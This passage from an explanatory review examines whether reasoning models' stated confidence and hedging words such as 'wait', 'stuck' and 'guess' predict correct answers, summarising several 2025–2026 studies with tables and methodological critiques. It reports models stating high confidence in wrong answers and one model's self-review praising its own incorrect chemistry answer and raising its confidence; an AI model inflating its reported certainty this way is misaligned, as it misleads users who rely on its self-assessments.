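Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same foundations, all with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, where reasoning does little to improve accuracy, so better problem-solving can't fully explain any improvement in calibration there. The table shows three of the pairs, with the ordinary model first.

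| Models | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
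| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Calibration and discrimination improved in every row, even where accuracy fell, partly because the reasoning models used more of the confidence scale. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two levels for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its choices more widely, though it rarely reported confidence below 55%.

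In 33 of 36 comparisons, covering six models and six question sets, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. That count may be wrong, because the published results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on every question set, which is very unlikely for two separate models. If one set of results is a copying error, the reasoning model still did better in at least 27 of the other 30 comparisons.

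The reasoning models' stated confidence was still unreliable on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level subjects that supplied the hardest questions outside mathematics. All six models had Brier scores between 0.275 and 0.385, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%. Their AUROCs were between 0.537 and 0.593, so their stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

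To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked the model to state its confidence again. Removing the part where it reasoned about its own confidence raised ECE on TriviaQA only slightly, from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had revisited raised ECE to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Accuracy hardly changed.

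The edited traces contained only steps that supported the final answer, so the model was rating an answer after a one-sided case for it. It became more overconfident, much as Palod and colleagues' participants accepted more answers after reading a one-sided argument. Removing hedges alone also made the model more overconfident (ECE 0.109), although its confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. The stated confidence therefore depends partly on the trace's tone, and a reader who treats the two as separate signs of reliability may count the same evidence twice.

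Ordinary models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better when the researchers gave them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This supports the view that reasoning models are better calibrated because of the reasoning itself, rather than some other difference in their training.

### Does longer reasoning lead to overconfidence?

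Making models reason for longer did not reliably improve their calibration. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait," to the end of finished traces, which made the models continue.

More worryingly, when Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, the models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older sets on which all four got over 90% right, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which they all got less than 40% right.

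A model can produce this pattern without adjusting its confidence. If it always stated 90%, its ECE would be 0.05 on a test where it got 95% right and 0.50 on a test where it got 40% right. Gemini came close to this, with a perfect negative correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five sets. Claude's correlation was weaker (−0.69), which suggests that its confidence fell more than Gemini's on difficult sets, although five points are very few for a correlation.

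To test the effect of longer reasoning, the researchers ran o3-mini and Claude at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The paper's summary states that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but its averages across the five sets show better calibration with more effort. The result depended on the questions:

- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%.
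- On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by more.

This is plausible, because a model can derive the answer to a physics problem but can't derive who won an obscure award. On questions like the one about the award, extra reasoning can add more text supporting a guess without making the guess more likely to be right.

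Mei and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, ECE rose with more reasoning effort, by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini became seven points more confident in answers that were still wrong. This matters to users who receive those answers, but the comparison excludes every question that longer reasoning fixed.

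#### Two weaker pieces of evidence

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that longer reasoning can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. They say the model settles on an answer early and then tends to write text that supports it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model not trained for long reasoning, on 47 trick questions. They used four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning, then asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

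| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The paper's main evidence is that expected calibration error (ECE) was highest after brief reasoning. But the ECE figures can't be right if they come from the same responses as the rest of the table. ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy without letting overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, so it can't be smaller than the overall difference between the two. With no reasoning, the paper reports an overall difference of 0.493 but an ECE of 0.044.

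The other columns suggest the opposite of the paper's argument. Between no reasoning and the longest reasoning, average confidence rose from about 0.95 to 0.98 while accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.74, so overconfidence roughly halved. This result is uncertain because only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable. The researchers discarded replies such as "moderately confident", which may have removed many of the less certain answers.

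Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested how well models predict experts' confidence in a statement, which is different from the models' confidence in their own answers. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, hid the labels showing how confident the scientists were in each, and asked models to predict the labels. With a larger thinking budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence. A model could make this mistake while correctly stating that it was unsure of its prediction.

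The same model predicted 45.0% of the labels correctly at its best thinking budget and 88.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than longer reasoning. That is probably true for this task, but the reports are public, so a search could have returned the hidden labels themselves.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning by the same model. Some reasoning could improve calibration over none, even if adding much more did not improve it further.

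Question difficulty also affects calibration. Longer reasoning improved calibration where it led to more right answers and worsened it where accuracy had stopped rising. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions even when accuracy fell. But the models could answer many of those questions, whereas SimpleQA's creators chose questions that GPT-4 had sometimes got wrong.

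The choice of measure can also turn one set of results into two opposite headlines, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 13 points |
| Average confidence on questions wrong both times | 70% | 80% |

Longer reasoning makes this model less overconfident overall but more confident in the mistakes it still makes. The third row matters most for deciding whether to use the model in general, and the last row matters for judging the risk of persuasive errors.

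The evidence suggests that reasoning usually brings a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but longer reasoning does not reliably improve the match further. High stated confidence after a long trace deserves particular caution when the question depends on an obscure fact.

### Asking a model to check its own trace

Mei and colleagues also gave a finished trace to a new session of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When they asked it to look for flaws, calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more confident after the review.

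In one published example, both o3-mini and Claude answered a chemistry question incorrectly. o3-mini's confidence started at 95% and stayed there after a neutral review prompt, but fell to 75% when the prompt asked for flaws. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% with either prompt, and its reviews praised the chemistry. A review can therefore raise a model's confidence without adding evidence, and the effect depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

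### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence might be poorly calibrated because it is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, or because it partly measures something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a method adapted from experiments in which rodents choose between two options and then decide whether to wait for a possible reward.

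In the first stage, a model answered a question and separately stated its confidence. In the second, it was given its answer again, along with its reasoning trace if it had one, and had to either give the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Nothing in the first stage hinted at the second. Kumaran could then use the same confidence ratings to calculate two AUROCs, one for how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and one for how well they separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld.

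The study compared stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, adjusted for calibration. The table gives results for confidence stated as one of ten levels. The "gap" is the AUROC for the later decision minus the AUROC for correctness.

| Result | Stated confidence | Option probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models: AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
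| Ordinary models: median gap | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning models: median gap | +0.16 | −0.03 |

Stated confidence was consistently a better predictor of what a model would do than of whether it was right. Among the reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B), this held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. On one set of difficult questions, Gemma 4 31B, a non-reasoning model, gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so the number gave little indication of which answers were right.

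Confidence could still measure correctness even if it predicts whether a model gives an answer better than whether the answer is right. Suppose a doctor orders a test whenever a patient's temperature is above 38°C. Temperature then predicts the doctor's orders perfectly and infections imperfectly, but it still measures illness rather than the doctor's intentions. If a model withheld every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence would likewise predict whether it answers better than whether it is right.

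Kumaran addressed this by removing the part of stated confidence that option probability could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been mostly noise. In the ordinary models, the remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Removing the part of option probability that stated confidence could predict left a remainder that predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

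That is good evidence that stated confidence in ordinary models contains something tied to the decision and not to whether it is correct, but the evidence is weaker for reasoning models. A reasoning model has usually chosen its answer in the trace before it writes the final one, so the probability of that last token is a poor measure of how uncertain it was along the way. Stated confidence was better than option probability at identifying right answers in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. Removing the part of stated confidence that option probability predicts may therefore leave plenty of information about correctness.

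The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B fit the same account. A simple classifier applied to them immediately after the answer, before the prompt mentioned withholding anything, could predict with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer. The AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. Kumaran and colleagues had found the stored assessment behind stated confidence at this same point in the text. Pushing the hidden states in a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

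The reasoning models' stated confidence still carried some information about correctness, and all of them withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But a user who reads "95%" probably takes it to mean that about 19 in 20 such answers are right. It is better evidence that the model would give the same answer if it could decline.

### What the probabilities inside a trace add

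The probabilities along a long trace may be more useful than a single probability at the end, which summarizes the trace poorly. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether they could predict if an answer was right from these probabilities alone, without seeing the question or the text.

At each token, they took the 20 most likely candidates and calculated a confidence score:

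cᵢ = −(1 ÷ 20) × Σ log Pᵢ(j)

Here Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the *j*th most likely candidate at position *i*. The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the others have very small probabilities and therefore large negative logarithms. With three candidates instead of 20, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give about 1.1.

A trace then becomes a sequence of scores that rise and fall as the model writes. The researchers trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict from the last 2,048 scores whether the final answer was right. They used 1,200 questions from each of three sets covering mathematics and science, with 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They tested the network on questions left out of its training.

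NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones better than simple summaries of the same scores. The scores near the end of a trace were the most informative, even when the researchers compared stretches of equal length. The network's input contains no words, so it cannot respond to "clearly" or a fluent sentence as a human reader might.

Using NeuralConf to weight the votes of the 128 traces improved accuracy only slightly over a simple majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1%, or about two more right answers on the 300 test questions. The gains on the other two sets were about one and two questions. However, majority voting already removes many errors, so this is a harsh test of whether the scores could warn a reader about a single trace.

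On ReClor, a set of logical-reasoning questions with plausible wrong options, the scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter model were only slightly better than chance at identifying right answers. They worked considerably better with a 7-billion-parameter model. On such questions, a network that judges answers by steady confidence scores may do as poorly as a person who judges them by smooth prose.

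Liu and colleagues didn't compare NeuralConf with stated confidence, so their results show that the probabilities contain useful information, but not that they contain more than the stated number. The method also needs labelled training examples and access to token probabilities. Developers of closed reasoning models generally don't provide those probabilities, so the stated number is still the only confidence figure most users can get.

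### How current models compare

The largest public comparison of stated confidence uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports the root-mean-square calibration error. This is like ECE, but it squares each bin's gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Two equally sized bins with gaps of 30 and 20 points would have an ECE of 25 and a root-mean-square error of about 25.5.

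In August 2025, the 33 models in the table had errors between 34 and 89 points. The top scorer answered 25.32% of the questions correctly and had an error of 50 points. That model was almost certainly GPT-5, since the University of Sydney (2026) gives GPT-5's score as 25.3%. Most models that scored below 10% had errors of more than 75 points, so they stated high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong.

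Models with similar accuracy had very different calibration errors, though. Two models that scored 21.64% and 20.32% had errors of 72 and 34, respectively, so the second was far better at stating low confidence on questions it couldn't answer.

These errors are larger than users would ordinarily meet. The exam's creators accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. This filter favours questions on which models, especially those used for the selection, are confidently wrong.

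The 2025 figures are also out of date for current systems. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam despite refusing 9% of the questions. A model that stated 85% confidence on average would be overconfident by 60 points if it scored 25%, but by only 32 points if it scored 53%, even if it were no better at judging its own answers. Showing that a newer model's stated confidence is more informative would therefore require a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, in addition to a lower calibration error.

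None of the calibration studies described here tested a model released in the second half of 2026. The evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones comes from open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier, though Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage grew with model size, which gives some reason to expect it in larger systems. The findings on reasoning effort are less likely to apply to newer models, because they come mainly from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in early 2025. Kumaran's results cover newer models from several developers, so the link between stated confidence and readiness to commit is the finding most likely to apply to current systems.

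## Do hedges and self-doubt in the reasoning signal a wrong answer?

A user who never asks for a confidence figure can judge a model's certainty only from its wording, and a trace full of "wait", "maybe" and "I am stuck" looks like a warning. Some of this wording is informative. Models are wrong more often than usual when their traces mention guessing or being stuck, and usually right when their traces contain no hedges. But "wait" and other signs of rechecking are about as common after a model has settled on its answer as before.

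### Words that go with wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) collected traces from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of questions. Both models got about 9% right on some 2,000 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and about 70% right on the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH. For each common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's average accuracy on that set. A ratio of 1 means that traces with the word were as accurate as average.

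| Word in the trace | Omni-MATH, R1 | Omni-MATH, Claude | Last Exam, R1 | Last Exam, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| could | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| position | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

R1 solved 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems overall but only about 30% of those where its trace contained "guess". The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain because the models got so few answers right, and the margin of error for "guess" in R1's traces is ±0.29.

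A human reader would also take "guess" and "stuck" as bad signs, but probably not "position", "combination" or "constraint", which are on the same list. The last three come up naturally in problems about counting and arranging things, and both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which covers such problems. The list therefore seems to pick out difficult kinds of question as well as expressions of doubt. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that words of uncertainty may simply be more common around harder problems. Someone who already knows a question is hard would then learn less from the word "stuck" than the table suggests.

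"Wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" are missing from the full list of more than 100 words that were consistently associated with lower accuracy. They may still be informative, because the method records only whether a word appears, not how often. If nearly every trace contains "wait", traces with that word must have close to average accuracy, even if traces that contain it 30 times are much less accurate.

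The researchers also measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained at least one hedge. The median was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, the harder set. Within each set, however, hedging was only weakly related to accuracy. The correlations were −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the figure for Claude could be due to chance.

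Those correlations may understate the signal, because the list of hedges included words that often express no doubt, such as "would" and "mainly", and left out "maybe". *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that labelled classroom conversations, and also found that hedges such as "might", "could" and "I think" appeared at a higher rate in the reasoning behind wrong labels.

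### How much would these words help a reader?

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues turned their list into a simple rule that treats an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. These appear to be "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". They tested the rule on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two rows of the table combine their results with the models' actual accuracy.

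| | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers whose trace has one of the words | 61% | 66% |
| Right answers whose trace has one of the words | 31% | 44% |
| Chance that any answer is right | 71% | 9% |
| Chance if one of the words appears | 55% | 6% |
| Chance if none of them appears | 81% | 14% |

On Omni-MATH, the rule would help someone decide which answers to check first, but not which to reject without checking, because more than half of the answers it marks as wrong are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, an answer whose trace contains none of the words is still wrong about 86% of the time, so a lack of visible doubt there is not good evidence that the answer is right.

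The rule may also do worse on new questions, because the researchers seem to have chosen the words using the same traces they tested it on. They report that it beat the models' stated confidence by a wide margin, but their method put stated confidence at a disadvantage. They in effect classed each answer as right or wrong at random, using the stated confidence as the probability of "right". Since the models stated high confidence almost every time, this method classed 139 of 140 answers from Humanity's Last Exam as right. A fairer test would have checked whether answers with lower stated confidence were wrong more often.

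### Traces with no hedges at all

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) found that a complete absence of hedges was a stronger signal. It tested seven reasoning models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to the right answer, so the absence of hedges was a good reason to accept an answer on these questions. Hedges were only weak evidence of a wrong answer, because the models' overall accuracy of about 80% means that roughly 75% of the answers with hedged traces were also right.

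Easy questions probably explain much of this. A model that recalls a fact or finishes a short calculation has little reason to write "maybe", and it would usually be right anyway. The contrast with Humanity's Last Exam fits that explanation, although the two studies also used different word lists.

Pandey and colleagues argue that doubt matters less if the model goes on to check its work. They therefore divide the number of hedges by the number of checking expressions, such as "let me check" or "verify":

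hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges ÷ (checking expressions + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checking expressions, so a trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checking expressions and 0.5 if it has 11. Across all models and question sets, the ratio separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the models' stated confidence. Combining the two raised AUROC to 0.79, so the wording held some information that stated confidence did not.

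How often a trace contains no hedges depends heavily on the model and on what the user sees:

| Model | Text available | Traces with no hedges | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

The Gemini percentage comes from only seven summaries, so it is almost useless as a measure of that model's accuracy. But the table shows that the same wording can be common for one model and rare for another. Summaries were also twice as likely as full traces to contain no hedges (35.4% against 17.7%), probably because summarising removes some of them. But the hedge-to-verify ratio was still informative for summaries, with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for full traces.

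In this study, software counted the hedges, using a separate word list for each model. A person skimming a long trace would not notice every hedge, and nobody has yet tested whether readers can detect the same signal unaided.

### Rechecking after the answer has settled

A model may write "wait" because it has found a problem, or because its training made such phrases a routine part of reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to distinguish the two cases. They cut traces off after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how its answer and the probability of that answer changed. They tested three open-weight models, mainly on mathematics, logic and science questions.

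In most traces, the model had no firm answer until a single sentence made it nearly as confident in its final answer as it would be at the end. On average, Gemma 4 reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often then questioned and rechecked their work, but they rarely changed their answers.

The researchers then counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". These were about as common after the answer had settled as before it, and no word became consistently more or less common across all three models. So a reader who sees "wait" can't tell whether the answer is still open. DeepSeek R1's repeated rechecking of the $5 wallet problem is an example of this.

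The later steps can evidently influence the answer if enough of the text is wrong. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in the later part of gpt-oss-20b's traces, 95% of the answers stayed the same, but when they altered half of the numbers, only 72% did. They therefore go a little too far in calling the later steps *epiphenomenal*, meaning that the steps accompany the answer without affecting it.

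The method also can't easily identify a recheck that worked. If a model wrote "wait", found a mistake and changed its answer, the largest jump in probability would usually come after that "wait", so the method would place the word before the settling point and count the recheck as part of the real reasoning. The rechecks after the settling point would then mostly be ones that didn't change the answer. Those can still be real checks, as when an accountant adds up a column twice and gets the same total.

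### Tentative phrases and the model's own confidence

So far, the question has been whether wording goes with right or wrong answers. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, asked instead which phrases go with a model's internal confidence in its answer. They used seven open-weight models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and proceeded in four steps:

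1. They added "So, the answer is" to the end of each reasoning trace and took the probability the model gave to its chosen option, as a share of the total for all the options. This was the model's confidence.
2. They split the trace into sequences of one to five words and counted how often each occurred.
3. They used regression to estimate how strongly each sequence predicted confidence.
4. They had the models answer again with instructions to avoid, or to use, the five sequences that most strongly predicted high confidence.

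The third step used a method called Lasso, which chooses the weights β that minimise

(1 ÷ 2D) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ·β)² + λ × Σ |βⱼ|

Here *D* is the number of traces, *yᵢ* is the model's confidence after trace *i*, and *fᵢ* lists how often each sequence occurs in that trace, scaled so that long traces don't dominate. The first term penalises poor predictions, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a short list of influential sequences.

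The table shows some results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The sequences leave out common words, so "answer wait let" could come from "the answer is B. Wait, let me check".

| Higher confidence | Weight | Lower confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| options hmm | +2.08 | really stuck | −8.76 |
| answer wait let | +1.54 | perhaps | −3.89 |
| option perhaps answer | +1.48 | km upstream | −3.45 |
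| answer alternatively perhaps | +1.25 | stuck | −3.13 |

Several phrases that sound tentative were associated with higher confidence, the opposite of what a reader would infer. The paper's discussion lists "perhaps" as one of them, but in its results "perhaps" alone has a clearly negative weight, and only some longer phrases containing the word have positive weights. "Stuck" was associated with low confidence, as it was with wrong answers in Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' study.

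One explanation for "answer wait let" is that a model writes it after naming an answer, when it has already settled on it, which would fit Scalena and colleagues' findings. Another is that the phrases reflect the type of question. Ozaki and colleagues pooled five sets of questions, and "km upstream" clearly comes from word problems about boats, while "option perhaps answer" suggests a comparison of multiple-choice options. If the model was less confident on mathematics than on reading comprehension, words typical of each would get weights even if they had no effect on confidence. In addition, some sequences with large weights occurred only two to four times in the whole collection.

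For this R1 model, the sequences that best predicted confidence had no weight in a separate regression predicting accuracy. So a reader who learned which phrases accompany high confidence would not necessarily be better at spotting wrong answers.

### Does changing the phrases change the confidence?

The fourth step tests whether the phrases cause high confidence or only accompany it. If they cause it, the models should become less overconfident when they avoid the phrases and more overconfident when they use them. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) means better calibration.

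| Model | ECE: original | ECE: avoid | ECE: use | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: avoid | Accuracy: use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 76% | 83% | 82% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
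| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27% | 50% | 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66% | 65% | 25% |

ECE fell in six of the seven models when they were told to avoid the phrases, and in five of the seven when they were told to use them. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases affect confidence, and say that encouraging them made the models more overconfident, as expected. But opposite instructions had much the same effect, so something other than the phrases probably caused a good part of the drop.

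Higher accuracy is one possible explanation for the lower ECE, since ECE falls if a model gives more right answers at the same level of confidence. R1 Qwen3's accuracy rose by about six points under both instructions. But Phi-4 mini's ECE more than halved when it was told to use the phrases, even though its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Its average confidence must then have been below about 38%, which would be surprising if the phrases raised confidence. Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model, started at 27% accuracy, also close to guessing, so the set-up may have stopped it from answering normally.

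The instruction to avoid the phrases apparently also warned about overconfidence. Nemotron's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.415 to 0.334 with that instruction, but only to 0.404 with a version that just banned the phrases. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the warning.

A further test gives better evidence of a causal effect. Instead of instructing the models to avoid the phrases, the researchers made them less likely to appear by lowering the scores of their tokens during generation. ECE fell in several of the five models tested, and accuracy generally did not fall. Banning the phrases gave inconsistent results and sharply lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy. However, even lowering the token scores changes the rest of the trace.

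Yoon and colleagues largely avoided this problem by removing hedges from finished traces. As a reader would expect, removing them raised stated confidence. The evidence that tentative phrases raise confidence is much weaker.

### Most wrong answers carry no warning

Many people read only the final answer, where hedges are rarer. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked in full and again with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The results concern final answers, not reasoning traces, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

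Without being asked to express uncertainty, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge did signal a higher risk of error. But the models hedged too rarely for the wording to separate right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.56). Someone who rejected every hedged answer would have avoided about 130 errors, but would also have rejected about 70 right answers and still accepted about 390 wrong ones.

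The problem is especially clear for questions with a missing detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which a model can answer only by guessing who the chief is. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Of the answers they did give, 52.0% were wrong, and only 5.7% mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

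The exact percentages depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements, so some answers they count as unhedged contained a mild qualification. The two raters agreed poorly on this category at first, and agreed completely only after rereading the definitions and rescoring it. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

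### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

Even if models don't use "probably" as people do, a reader could learn what it means from a particular model, provided the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence by generating more responses to the same question and checking how many contradicted the sentence. They averaged that confidence over sentences with the same hedge. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the word's value would be 0.8.

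To measure consistency, the researchers compared this average with the model's confidence in new sentences containing the same hedge. They also scored how closely the order of the hedges matched from one set of questions to another, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Order, with unhedged sentences | Order, hedges only |
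|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The values transferred fairly well to new questions from the same set, but less well to other sets. A person who learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about history could therefore misread it in answers about chemistry. Larger models were generally more consistent but did not distinguish more sharply between hedges.

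The order was stable mostly because hedged sentences differed from unhedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the order became much less consistent for most of the models. Readers can reasonably take a hedge as a sign of somewhat lower confidence, but the model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" is only weak evidence of how confident it is.

These were short answers, and the models were told to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. Hedges in a reasoning trace may be even less consistent, because they can refer to a passing idea as well as to the answer. Liu and Cohan say that longer reasoning needs separate study.

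### When visible doubt is worth heeding

Doubt in a trace is most informative when it is specific and unusual for the model. "I'm stuck, so I'll guess" describes a failure to solve the problem. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' study, the words "stuck" and "guess" were associated with lower accuracy for both models and on both question sets. "Wait, let me check", followed by the same result, is often part of a model's normal style, so it gives little reason to reject the answer, though the reader can look at whether the check found anything.

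A lack of hedging suggests a correct answer only if the model tends to hedge when it is struggling. It was a good sign in full traces on multiple-choice questions that the models mostly got right, but a poor one on Humanity's Last Exam and in short factual answers. Training may not completely fix this problem. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that can insert a marker of uncertainty into its reasoning, but the model still gives some wrong answers without one.

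## How can the calibration of a displayed rationale be measured?

A displayed rationale can be well calibrated in three senses. The certainty it expresses can match the model's intrinsic confidence, the certainty it expresses can match how often such answers are right, or readers' confidence in the answer can match how often such answers are right. Each sense needs its own test, because a rationale can pass one and fail the others.

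### Three tests that can disagree

The table gives invented averages for three batches of answers.
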